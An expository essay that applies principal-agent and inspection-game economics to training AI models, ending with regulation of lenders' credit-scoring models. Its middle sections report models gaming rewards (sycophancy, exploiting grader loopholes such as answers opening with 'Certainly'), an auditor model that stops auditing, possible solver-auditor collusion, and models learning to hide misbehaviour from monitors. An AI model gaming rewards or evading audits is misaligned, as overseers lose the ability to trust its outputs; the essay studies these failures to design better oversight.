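A worker can also neglect useful work that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom built their 1991 model around this problem, and their leading example was a dispute over whether to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill the skills that the tests covered.

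Their starkest result concerns a builder who renovates a house. Without a bonus, he is content to work a fixed number of hours and divide them between speed and care as the owner asks. She can measure his speed but not his care, and a job done without any care is worthless to her. If she offers even a small bonus for speed, he earns more by moving every hour from care to speed, so he does. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if she can measure speed perfectly and he doesn't mind risk. This explains why homeowners rarely include a bonus for finishing on time in renovation contracts, though delays are common and annoying. Commercial buyers, who can specify and check quality more easily, often do.

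The builder is an extreme case, because at a flat wage he doesn't care how he divides his time. When the worker does have a preference, the best slope on the measured task need not be zero. It falls if effort on that task makes the unmeasured one harder, and it rises if the two are easier to do together. If teaching arithmetic well made it easier for a teacher to encourage curiosity, rewarding arithmetic scores would help with both.

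Besides changing the slope of pay, an employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person on strong incentives and the others to someone on a flat wage, or forbid activities that compete with the unmeasured work. Ownership also matters. In the fast-food chains Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee loses money if he lets the restaurant's long-term value decline, so a steep reward for current sales is less dangerous. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, describes the move from models that looked only at pay to this broader view of incentives.

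Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of an answer. A share λ of its motivation comes from the measured reward, and the rest from what the developer truly wants. For each quality they compute an index,

D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ),

where r is the quality's weight in the reward and w is its true importance. An unmeasured quality has r = 0. If λ is 0.5, a reward that counts accuracy at half its importance and pleasing the user at double gives indices of 0.75 for accuracy, 1.5 for pleasing and 0.5 for anything unmeasured. They read the high index for pleasing as a prediction of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

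Wang and Huang prove that the unmeasured qualities get less effort than they should, and they call reward hacking a structural equilibrium that no patch can remove. The proof depends on assuming that every quality competes for the same budget and that none makes another easier to achieve, which rules out the favourable case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Their claim that an index above 1 always means too much effort is false, because only the indices' relative sizes matter when the budget is fixed. For example, if three equally important qualities have indices of 1.5, 5.5 and 0.5, and quality grows with the square root of effort, the first gets about 7 percent of the effort when it should get a third. Calculating the index also requires the developer to know the true weights, w, and if she knew them for all the qualities she could measure, she could use them in the reward.

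Their argument about tools is more useful. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If each tool and each pair adds a separate way to do the job badly, a developer who writes one test per tool covers 18 percent of those ways with ten tools and under 10 percent with twenty. A test of the finished task could cover many pairs at once, so actual coverage may fall more slowly.

### What noise costs when the worker is a model

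Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an employer gains nothing from monitoring the actions of a risk-neutral worker. The result depends on letting the worker keep the project's returns, which a developer can rarely arrange for a model. It therefore doesn't imply that monitors are useless for a model trained to maximise average reward, even though such a model is risk-neutral. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that firms have the same difficulty, and that when the employer's benefit is hard to observe, incentives go wrong even if everyone is risk-neutral.

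Noise still costs a developer something, but the cost is training data. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a common method in which a model writes several answers to a question and training favours those that score above the group's average. An automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer and makes random mistakes. Let J be the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If p is the chance of a wrong answer, σ the spread of the rewards and η the learning rate, then p changes at the rate

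−η(J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

Training eliminates wrong answers if J is positive and makes them dominant if J is negative. If J is zero, the model learns nothing. As long as J is positive, more noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result. In experiments, a small language model trained on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted test results showed the same change of direction at zero.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report similar tolerance of wrong rewards in other experiments. One model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 5 to 72 percent even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, which leaves J at 0.2. With clean rewards it reached 76 percent. But a different model collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were reversed, where J is 0.4. Slower learning can also mean a worse model, because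 training runs end. At a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 14.6 when most of the errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

A developer who knows a checker's error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests a checker that accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones. One correction subtracts 0.1 from each reward and divides by 0.7, so an accepted answer earns about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. On six mathematics benchmarks, models trained with corrected rewards performed about as well as models trained with error-free rewards.

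This correction widens the gap between acceptance and rejection from 1 to 1.43. With a noisy measure, the café owner would do the opposite because the manager dislikes risk.

The monitoring intensity principle still applies in a different form. A reward is often a weighted sum of several scores, and the slope on a monitor is then its weight relative to the others. If the errors are independent, a monitor with weight w and noise variance V adds w²V to the variance of the reward, and training needs more answers to learn the same thing when that variance is higher. The value of precision therefore still grows with the square of the weight, so a developer should spend the most on making the most heavily weighted scores precise.

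### How much weight an accurate monitor deserves

The result about faking doesn't depend on risk aversion, so it applies to a trained model more directly than the result about noise does. The costs c and k need a different interpretation, since a model doesn't suffer from effort and the developer doesn't pay it for faking. A low cost of faking means that training can easily find an output that raises the score without doing the task. The waste comes from the model giving such outputs instead of useful ones.

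Gupta and Joshi summarise controlled arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted faults in the checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. When it accepted any answer beginning with "Certainly", learning stalled at 64.3 percent. The model did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trick earned and how often the model used it before training.

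A monitor's accuracy before training measures how well its score predicts good answers among those the model writes now. Rewarding the model for that score changes which answers it writes, so the developer also needs to know how the score responds to everything the model could learn to do, including things it now does rarely. In Holmstrom's theorem, the worker can affect the signal only through his effort, so a signal that predicts effort is also fit to reward. This no longer follows if he can affect the signal in some other way.

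A model's answers could be checked in two ways. One is a set of crude tests that accept 70 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, at random. The other is a language model judge that is always correct, except that it accepts any answer opening with a certain phrase. Before training, 1 percent of the answers open with the phrase, and all of those are wrong. Of the rest, 60 percent are right. The judge is then correct 99 percent of the time and the tests about 74 percent.

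If the developer rewards the model on the judge's verdict alone, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average and opening with the phrase earns 1, so training favours the phrase. Once nine in ten answers open with it, the judge is wrong about nine in ten. If the developer uses the tests alone, an honest attempt earns 0.5 and opening with the phrase earns 0.2, so training favours honest attempts.

She can still use the judge. If she adds its verdict to that of the tests with weight w, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.6w and the phrase earns 0.2 + w, so honest attempts do better as long as w is below 0.75. Within that limit, the judge helps by widening the gap between right and wrong honest answers. The limit doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy. If only one answer in 10,000 had opened with the phrase, the judge would have been correct 99.99 percent of the time and the limit would still be 0.75,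 though the model might have taken longer to find the phrase in training.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which compared checkers for mathematics answers, reports a similar case. A small language model trained to judge answers did well on a fixed set. When it was used as the reward, its scores rose, but a stronger model that re-marked answers to 1,000 fresh questions at each checkpoint gave lower scores. Training eventually collapsed. A rule-based checker did not fail this way. Such checkers reject many right answers because of their format, but according to Gupta and Joshi they seldom accept wrong ones. In another experiment in the survey, 94 percent of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted.

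A more accurate grader is still worth having. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with two different graders. The weaker grader agreed with a panel of reference models on 76 to 82 percent of judgements, and the stronger one on 92 percent. The model trained with the weaker grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200, while the model trained with the stronger grader reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. However, the stronger grader still gave credit that the panel rejected. A test on ordinary answers is more informative about these graders than about the judge in the example, because the graders differed in overall quality, whereas the judge has a single large flaw.

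A developer cannot find the hole by watching the training run alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that a complete record of prompts, answers and verdicts gives no advantage in detecting reward hacking if the checker is the only source of feedback. Many different subsets of the accepted answers could be the correct ones, and training would produce the same record in each case. Rising reward could therefore reflect real improvement or a growing share of tricks, just as the score is 1 in every row of the faking table.

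The developer needs some information from outside the reward, so she again needs the costly audit. Before training, she can have people or other models search for outputs that fool the monitor, and set the monitor's weight according to what they find. During training, she can have people mark a random sample of answers. If they mark 100 at each checkpoint, they have a 63 percent chance of seeing the phrase when it opens 1 percent of answers, and a better than 99 percent chance when it opens 5 percent. Monitors that read the model's own reasoning or activations need further precautions. The model may learn to conceal misbehaviour as well as to fake success, and training can alter the internals being read unless the developer reads them from a frozen copy.

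## A solver and an auditor trained against each other

In the examples so far, the owner, lender or developer chose how often to check. During a large training run, a developer may leave that choice to a second model and reward it for the misbehaviour it finds. This gives the second model its own incentives, which can matter more than the penalties on the first model.

### Becker's offender

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from anything else he could do with his time. If the offence is worth Y to him, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing f, his expected utility is

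pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

For a risk-neutral person, this is Y − pf. An offence worth 50 is then equally unattractive whether the offender faces a 25 percent chance of a fine of 240 or a 5 percent chance of a fine of 1,200.

But the two policies don't cost the same. American police and courts spent over $3 billion in 1965, and they spent about $2,000 for each person arrested for a major felony. A fine costs society almost nothing, because it only moves money from one person to another. Becker concluded that if offenders are neutral to risk, the state should catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. He thought the cost of catching people might explain why Anglo-Saxon countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

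The evidence Becker had suggested that real offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his theory means that they like taking risks. A model trained to maximise average reward is closer to neutral about risk, so for a model Becker's reasoning again favours rare audits and large penalties.

### An auditor that checks only when it pays

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, objected to analyzing the police as if they were the weather. Police have less reason to patrol when they find that nobody is speeding, whereas carrying umbrellas doesn't affect how often it rains.

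Agarwal and colleagues, a group at Princeton, apply this kind of game to two language models. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to send each answer to a reliable but expensive check. The solver can behave well or misbehave, for instance by giving a persuasive wrong answer. Misbehaving brings it an extra reward g, but an audit that finds the misbehaviour cuts its reward by R, the reward gap. If the auditor checks a share a of the answers, training discourages misbehaviour when

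aR > g.

The auditor earns c for each catch. It pays k for every audit, and a further e, the false-positive cost, when the answer turns out to be fine. If the solver behaves well in a share h of its answers, the average audit earns

(1 − h)c − he − k,

and training encourages auditing when this is positive.

In equilibrium, neither model can earn more by changing its behaviour alone. If the auditor checked everything, the solver would always behave well, and the auditor would then lose reward on every check. If it checked nothing, the solver would always misbehave, and checking would pay. So each model must sometimes do one thing and sometimes the other, which it will only do if both options earn the same. This gives

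a = g/R and h = (c − k)/(c + e).

Suppose the gain from misbehaving is 0.5, the reward gap is 2, a catch earns 1, an audit costs 0.2 and a false positive costs 0.6. The auditor checks 25 percent of the answers, and the solver behaves well in 50 percent. Changing one reward at a time gives these results:

| Change | Audits | Good answers | Misbehaviour that no audit catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
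| Reward gap of 4 | 12.5% | 50% | 43.8% |
| Gain from misbehaving of 0.25 | 12.5% | 50% | 43.8% |
| Reward for a catch of 2 | 25% | 69% | 23.1% |
| False-positive cost of 0.2 | 25% | 67% | 25% |
| Audit cost of 0.1 | 25% | 56% | 32.8% |

Doubling the reward gap discourages the solver at first. The auditor then finds less to catch, so it audits less, and the solver goes back to misbehaving. Misbehaviour rises until auditing is again just worthwhile, which happens when half the answers are bad, as before. Fewer of those bad answers are now audited, so the heavier penalty leaves the developer with more undetected misbehaviour than she started with.

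Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no impact on crime*, drew this conclusion about criminals and the police. The gain from crime makes no difference either. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) argues that models of evolving strategies in finite populations can remove the paradox. Changing the inspector's rewards does work in the Princeton model, but Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, found a version of the game in which it has the opposite effect.

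Becker's advice still holds if the developer can commit to an audit rate, because the penalty loses its effect only when the auditor is free to stop auditing. If the developer fixed the rate at 26 percent in the training code, misbehaviour would always earn less reward than good behaviour. Doubling the reward gap would let her get the same result with a rate of 13 percent.

Human behaviour falls between the two theories. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, heavier punishment led inspectors to inspect less, as Tsebelis would expect, but it also deterred offenders more than the equilibrium predicts.

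Trained models may never settle at the equilibrium percentages. If the solver behaves well in 60 percent of its answers, auditing lowers the auditor's reward, so the auditor gradually checks less. Once it checks fewer than 25 percent of answers, the solver earns more reward by misbehaving, and the share of good answers starts to fall. When that share drops below 50 percent, auditing raises the auditor's reward again, so the auditor checks more. The two rates can cycle like this indefinitely, and theoretical work on common learning methods confirms that such cycles occur. Agarwal and colleagues therefore judge their method by what the trained models do and use the formula only as a guide.

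### Giving the auditor a reason to continue

*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) derives the best contract for a principal who cannot commit to auditing. She orders goods from a producer who alone knows whether his costs are high or low, and decides after production whether to audit him. As in the Princeton model, her audit rate is a best reply to the rate at which he lies. Khalil had already made this point in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts* (1991). The contract has to give him a reason to comply and her a reason to audit, so it has to tolerate some lying.

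In the usual theory, a principal pays a low-cost producer more than his costs to get him to admit that they are low. Khalil found that when the principal cannot commit to auditing, the producer gets no extra pay and she audits more often than she would if she could commit. Audits then have to supply the deterrence that the extra pay would have supplied. She also orders more from a high-cost producer than she would if she knew his costs. Similarly, in *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit*, a borrower whose lender cannot promise to audit does best to lie some of the time.

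Crémer (1995) showed in *Arm's Length Relationships* that easier inspection can even make matters worse, because a principal who can learn about the agent's performance more easily may find it harder to carry out her threats.

Suppose the café owner says she will dismiss the manager after a bad month. For him, the effort of working hard is a loss of 10, and dismissal would be a loss of 40. Working hard cuts the chance of a bad month from 50 to 20 percent, which reduces his expected loss from dismissal by 12. That is more than the 10 he loses through effort, so he works hard. Now suppose she can easily find out whether he is capable. If he is, she will keep him even after a bad month, because a replacement would probably be worse. A capable manager who knows this has nothing to gain from working hard.

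Crémer (2010), in *Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard*, found that a principal who receives less information can give the agent stronger incentives to reveal what he knows. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, uses a mediator to limit what the principal learns. The agent reports to the mediator, who picks a contract at random, and the principal sees the contract but not the report. This can leave her uncertain enough for an audit to be worthwhile.

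Crémer's problem arises only if the principal can relent. Reward code that deducts two points after every failed check does so automatically. But a developer who has promised to scrap any model that fails a safety test may find it harder to keep that promise if the model's internals suggest that the fault is small and easy to repair. If the team training the model expects her to give in, the threat no longer gives them much reason to be careful.

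A principal can also delegate audits to someone whose rewards differ from its own. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) studies a government that cannot commit to a policy for auditing taxpayers. The government can do as well as one that can commit if it leaves the audits to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. A developer does something similar when she gives an auditor 2 points for a catch worth only 1 to her.

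Delegation fails if the auditor colludes with the agent. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be completely useless, even when the penalties for fraud are very high. Collusion is a concern for the Princeton design because its solver and auditor start as copies of the same model, and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that the design is robust to it.

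David Rahman proposed in 2012 that a principal could keep a monitor alert by occasionally arranging violations for it to find. In the numerical example, the auditor keeps checking as long as no more than half the answers it sees are good. If the developer secretly replaces 30 percent of the solver's answers with ones she knows are bad, up to 71 percent of the remaining answers can be good before the auditor stops checking. If she replaces half, all the remaining answers can be good and the auditor will still check. The planted answers must look like the solver's own, and the auditor spends effort on them that it could have spent on real ones.

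### Two coding models and eight sets of rewards

Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open programming model, as both solver and auditor. The solver receives a programming problem and either writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor reads the problem and the program, then either writes one test that it expects the program to fail or stays silent. Existing tests determine whether the program is correct. In each of 80 rounds, the researchers trained the solver for 75 steps while keeping the auditor fixed, then trained the auditor for 75 steps while keeping the solver fixed.

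There are eight reward profiles. Under the default profile, the solver gets 1 point for a correct program and 0.1 for abstaining. It loses 1 point for a wrong program that the auditor catches, but gets 0.1 if the auditor misses it. The auditor gets 1 point for a catch and loses 1 for a false positive. The other profiles change a few of these numbers. One raises the reward for abstaining to 0.55, while another gives the auditor 1.7 points for a catch and cuts its penalty for a false positive to 0.55.

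Before each round, one of the profiles was chosen by a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it has to learn. The algorithm kept an average of the results under each profile, with more weight on recent rounds. It added a random amount to each average, usually a larger one for profiles it had tried less, and picked the profile with the highest total.

It tried to improve the principal's value, a score for what the developer wants from the two models together. A correct program scores highest, a wrong program that the auditor catches scores lower, and abstaining earns a small credit. A wrong program that the auditor misses carries a heavy penalty.

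On 200 held-out tasks, wrong programs fell from 61.9 percent of the solver's samples to 28.6 percent. Three other methods, trained for the same total number of steps, barely changed the rate. It ended at 59.8 percent when the two models kept the default profile throughout, 60.8 percent when they kept a simple profile of ones and zeros, and 62.2 percent when the solver trained alone. The 28.6 percent rate is 52 percent lower than the best of these, 59.8 percent.

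The run with the default profile failed because the auditor stopped auditing. By round 46, it was silent 99.7 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the problem their theory describes, in which the auditor has too little incentive to keep checking once correct programs become common.

That may be only part of the explanation, because about 60 percent of the held-out samples were still wrong. The default profile also deducts 2 points from the auditor for an invalid test and 0.15 for a valid test that misses a bug, but nothing for staying silent. If a fifth of the auditor's tests were invalid, more than 45 percent of all its tests would have to catch a bug for testing to score better than silence, even if every program were wrong. Once the auditor is silent, the solver has no reason to abstain, because a wrong program earns the same 0.1 as abstaining and a correct one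 earns 1.

The lower error rate carried over to the 400 tasks Agarwal and colleagues used from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. The bandit-trained solver gave wrong programs on 56.75% of the tasks, compared with 84.0% for the profile of ones and zeros. When it attempted a task, it was right more often than any other model in the comparison. But it abstained so often that the principal's value was lower than with the original model.

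The solver lost very few correct programs by abstaining. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, 99 percent of its programs failed, compared with 85 percent across all the problems. The principal's value also includes credit for caught errors, so a pair of models that attempts everything and catches many of its own mistakes can score higher than a pair that often declines.

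### How much the auditor contributed

Each method had only one main training run, so some of the difference could be luck. *Alignment as equilibrium design*, a post by one of the paper's four authors, gives a very different figure for the headline result, a 32 percent reduction on held-out tasks, apparently from an earlier round of experiments.

It is also unclear how much the bandit algorithm added, because it used the profiles about equally often (8 to 11 times each), and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Across its 80 choices, the average reward was about 0.17 points for abstaining and about 0.02 for an undetected wrong program, compared with 0.1 for both under the default profile. The solver may have learned to abstain simply because the average rewards favoured it. A run with rewards fixed at those averages, or one that chose profiles at random, would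 help to show whether the algorithm's choices mattered.

The other two baselines gave the solver no reason to abstain, since abstaining and writing a wrong program both earned nothing. Agarwal and colleagues tried giving a solver trained alone 0.1 points for abstaining, and it then abstained on 97.5 percent of the samples, which suggests that a bonus alone isn't enough. But the developer has tests for every training problem, so she could also deduct points from a solver trained alone whenever its program fails. Comparing the audited solver with that one would show more directly what the auditor adds.

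Agarwal and colleagues also paired solvers and auditors from different stages of the bandit run. Averaged over all the auditors, the principal's value rose from 0.049 with the original solver to 0.242 with the final one. Averaged over all the solvers, it rose from 0.043 with the original auditor to 0.197 with the auditor from round 22, then fell to 0.173 by the end. Training the solver therefore accounted for more of the gain, and the later rounds did little to improve the auditor. The auditor's tests didn't help much with repairs either, since the solver fixed 10 programs when it revised them using the tests but broke 13 that had been correct.

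An auditor can still be useful when it is weaker than the solver. Training with a 3-billion-parameter auditor from the same family, instead of a 7-billion-parameter one, reached a principal's value of 0.17.

Programming is an unusually favourable test, because running a program reliably shows whether it works. A commenter on the post objected that many alignment methods work well when such a check exists, and that the harder problem is getting good behaviour where nobody can check. The commenter also noted that the approach doesn't use methods that inspect the model's internals. The auditor reads only the problem and the finished program.

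### Checking answers that the auditor passed

Agarwal and colleagues propose another protocol for tasks without reliable tests. The auditor reads every answer, and a more expensive judge, such as a person or a debate between models, reviews all the answers it flags. The judge also reviews a random sample of the rest, and neither model is told which. If the judge finds an error in this sample, both the solver and the auditor can lose points, so the auditor cannot avoid penalties by not flagging answers.

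Suppose the auditor flags 60 percent of bad answers and 10 percent of good ones, and the judge also reviews 5 percent of the rest. The judge then reviews 62 percent of bad answers and 14.5 percent of good ones. With a perfect judge and the earlier reward gap of 2, a bad answer loses 1.24 points on average, well over the 0.5 it gains. If the solver responds by giving only good answers, the judge has to review only 14.5 percent of them, compared with just over 25 percent if it chose which answers to review at random.

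The random reviews alone cannot deter the solver, because a bad answer would lose only 0.1 points on average if the auditor stopped flagging anything. But the reviews would still reveal errors, which would give the developer evidence that the auditor had stopped working. They also let her estimate how good the answers are overall, if she counts each randomly reviewed answer 20 times to make up for the 19 in 20 that the judge skipped. With this weighting, one unusual answer can change the estimate a lot.

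### Which quantities access to internals would change

If an auditor could read the solver's activations as well as its program, checking might take fewer resources or become more accurate. The auditor might also be able to tell a solver that tried and failed from one that misbehaved. The gain from misbehaving and the points for catches and penalties would stay the same unless the developer changed them.

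Agarwal and colleagues extend their model to checks that make mistakes. Let T and F be the check's true positive and false positive rates, and let ε be the chance that an answer comes out the opposite way from what the solver was aiming for. The equilibrium audit rate becomes

a = g / [(1 − 2ε)(T − F)R].

A less accurate check requires more audits, and so does a solver that makes more honest mistakes. The auditor, meanwhile, keeps checking as long as the share of audits that report misbehaviour is above

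(e + k)/(c + e),

which is 50 percent with the earlier rewards. The solver therefore aims to behave well in a share

h = [(1 − ε)T + εF − (e + k)/(c + e)] / [(1 − 2ε)(T − F)].

Take a check that reads only the answer, with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent, and let ε be 10 percent. The possible improvements then have these effects:

| Improvement | Audits | Solver aims to behave well |
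|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% |
| Audit cost falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 45% | 52% |
| True positive rate rises to 95% | 37% | 54% |
| False positive rate falls to 2% | 40% | 36% |
| Check judges what the solver was aiming for | 36% | 43% |
| All four | 27% | 55% |

Making each audit take fewer resources improves the solver's behaviour without changing the audit rate. A higher true positive rate also improves behaviour, and it reduces the number of audits needed. Judging the solver by its aim removes the effect of ε, because the solver no longer loses points for honest mistakes or escapes a penalty when a shortcut happens to give the right result.

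In this model, reducing false positives makes the solver behave worse, because the auditor is rewarded whenever the check flags misbehaviour, even wrongly. With fewer false positives, the auditor expects less reward from auditing, so it will check only if there is more real misbehaviour to find. The developer can offset this by raising the reward for a catch from 1 to about 1.12. If false positives are common enough and the reward for a catch is large enough, the auditor will check everything even when the solver always behaves well. This gives the solver a strong reason to keep behaving well, but the developer pays for an audit of every answer.

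Reading the internals could also help the auditor choose which answers to check. The formulas above would then no longer apply, because they assume that good and bad answers are equally likely to be audited. In the flagging example, the solver was deterred because 62 percent of bad answers reached the judge. So did 14.5 percent of good answers, which lost no points because the judge was perfect, but the developer still had to pay for their review. Better flags would send a larger share of bad answers and a smaller share of good ones to the judge, provided training didn't also make the misbehaviour harder to detect.

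If the auditor cannot choose its targets this way, the solver would behave well only 62.5 percent of the time, even if audits were free and perfect. The auditor would still lose 0.6 points whenever it checked a good answer, so it would stop auditing once good answers became common enough. The developer would have to remove that penalty or set a fixed audit rate herself.

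## A regulator who inspects a lender's prediction model

A regulator with the complete code of a lender's credit-scoring model may still be unable to tell how it treats a particular kind of borrower, because the model may combine hundreds of facts about each applicant in more ways than anyone could read through. She has to work from a short description of the model and decide what the description should cover.

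*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021, revised 2023 and 2024) treats the regulation of a lender's prediction model as a principal-agent problem, with the regulator as principal and the lender as agent. The regulator doesn't set the lender's pay, and can only permit some models and forbid others.

### What each side wants, and who moves first

The lender chooses a function f that turns an applicant's file x into a predicted chance of repayment. Let y be 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. The lender wants accurate predictions, so it minimises the average of

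(y − f(x))².

If nothing restricts it, it chooses the function f_L, which gives the true repayment rate for every kind of file. The regulator prefers another function, f_R, and she minimises the average of

(f(x) − f_R(x))².

The regulator's goals may differ from the lender's because she dislikes a gap between the average scores of majority and minority applicants, or because she cares mostly about how well the scores predict repayment in a recession.

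The regulator sees only a summary of f, the coefficients from a linear regression of its scores on a few variables, because she can't read the whole function. She first announces which coefficients she will accept, and the lender then chooses any function that meets her condition. In the simplest version of the model, both sides know the data equally well, so her only disadvantage is that she can't read the whole function.

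Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender will follow the regulator's wishes on the part of the function that the summary covers and keep its own preferred version of the rest. The lender has no reason to change the rest in response to the condition, because with squared errors the two parts add to its loss separately. The lender also can't avoid a condition on one variable by using a close substitute, because the regulator runs the regression on the scores themselves and the substitute's effect appears in the same coefficient.

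### A summary that misses the harmful part

Half of a lender's applicants have defaulted before. Whether or not they have defaulted, one in five has a home-equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against their house. Applicants with a credit line repay more often than others in good times but less often in a recession. The lender therefore adds 10 points for a credit line. The regulator, who worries about recessions, would subtract 10 but agrees with the lender about everything else.

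| Applicant | Share | Lender's score | Regulator's preferred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past default, no credit line | 40% | 88 | 92 |
| No past default, credit line | 10% | 98 | 82 |
| Past default, no credit line | 40% | 68 | 72 |
| Past default, credit line | 10% | 78 | 62 |

A general-purpose explanation is based on the variable that accounts for most of the variation in the lender's scores. Here that is past default, which accounts for 86 percent. The average score is 90 for people without a past default and 70 for people with one. The regulator's preferred scores have the same averages, so she would approve the lender's model unchanged.

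The credit line accounts for only 14 percent of the variation, but a summary based on it shows that the lender and the regulator disagree. People with a credit line score 88 on average and people without one score 78, while the regulator wants averages of 72 and 82. If she insists on her averages, the lender's best response is to use her preferred scores for all four groups.

She could instead allow only functions simple enough to read in full. If that limits them to one variable, she would choose past default and give everyone a score of 90 or 70. This score ignores the credit line, so its errors are smaller than those of the lender's own model.

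Other disagreements lead to different rankings. The table gives the typical distance (root mean square, in points) between the scores the lender ends up using and the scores the regulator wants.

| How the regulator wants a credit line to count | Simple function | Any function, summary by past default | Any function, summary by credit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus 10 points; the lender adds 10 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
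| Plus 6 points; the lender adds 10 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Not at all; the lender adds 10 without a past default and subtracts 10 with one | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When the disagreement is mild, even an explanation that misses it is better for the regulator than a simple function, because the lender's use of the credit line is closer to what she wants than ignoring the credit line would be. In the last row, the lender's additions and subtractions cancel out on average, so neither summary reveals them. The simple function is better there because it is exactly what she wants.

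More generally, Blattner and colleagues find that the regulator should allow complex functions if the part of the disagreement, f_L − f_R, that her summary leaves unexplained is smaller than the part of f_R that a simple function would leave unexplained. The best summary uses the variables that best predict the disagreement. If she is worried about a gap between two groups, these are the variables that best predict group membership, even if they predict repayment poorly.

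A rule that requires simple models can create the conflict it is meant to prevent. Suppose a company builds a diagnostic score from its own sample of patients, and a hospital with older patients wants to use it. If the score can be flexible enough to give the right risk for every kind of patient, both want the same score. With a simple score, avoiding errors for some patients means making errors for others, and the company and the hospital would make that trade-off differently.

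### Credit cards and a gap in approvals

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a new credit card in 2012. They had 518 variables for each person and predicted whether the person would go two years without defaulting on the card. About 85 percent did not default. The researchers inferred from names and addresses that about a fifth of the sample belonged to ethnic or racial minorities.

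The complex model used all 518 variables and was built with boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables. Each explanation was also a regression on five variables, but it predicted the complex model's scores. The general explanation used variables chosen to predict repayment, and the targeted one used variables chosen to predict minority status. The researchers measured the results on the 20 percent of files they had kept out of training, and assumed that the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85 percent.

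| Model | Squared error | Gap in average score (points) | Gap in approval rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no conditions | 0.093 | 10.1 | 4.5 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.103 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.103 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 0.110 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 0.114 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Complex, regulator's choice | 0.108 | 0.9 | −2.3 |

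The complex model with a targeted explanation predicts repayment better than either simple model and has a smaller gap in approvals. Its variables include the average credit limit on a person's cards and whether the person usually pays off the balance. In the lender's own model, a credit limit one standard deviation higher was associated with a predicted default risk about 4 points lower, with the other four variables held fixed. Under the regulator's condition, it was associated with a risk about 1 point higher.

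The two explanations differ less than the approval figures suggest. The results imply that the regulator's penalty is roughly 0.31 times the gap in average scores. With that penalty, the general explanation achieves about 57 percent of the possible improvement over leaving the lender alone, by the regulator's own measure, while the targeted one achieves about 66 percent and the best simple model achieves none. The approval gap of zero is partly due to the 85 percent cut-off, since the regulator's ideal model would approve minority applicants more often than others.

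The five-variable model is also a rather weak competitor. A linear model on all the variables had a squared error of 0.096, close to the boosted trees' 0.093, so most of the lost accuracy came from dropping variables rather than from requiring a linear formula. A regulator who banned boosted trees but allowed long linear formulas would give up little accuracy, though she would have over 500 coefficients to read. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) compared readable and complex rules for choosing customers to target and found a similar loss. The readable rule didn't target too many or too few people overall, but it captured less of the difference between customers.

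In a second test, the regulator cared only about a recession. Blattner and colleagues took 50,000 people whose card applications lenders had recently rejected, and assumed that all of them would default in a recession and none in good times. The lender gave the recession a weight of 20 percent. The general explanation cut the squared error in a recession from 0.178 to 0.156, and the targeted one cut it to just under 0.156. The regulator's ideal model had an error of 0.151. Targeting made little difference because both explanations used similar facts about past trouble with debt.

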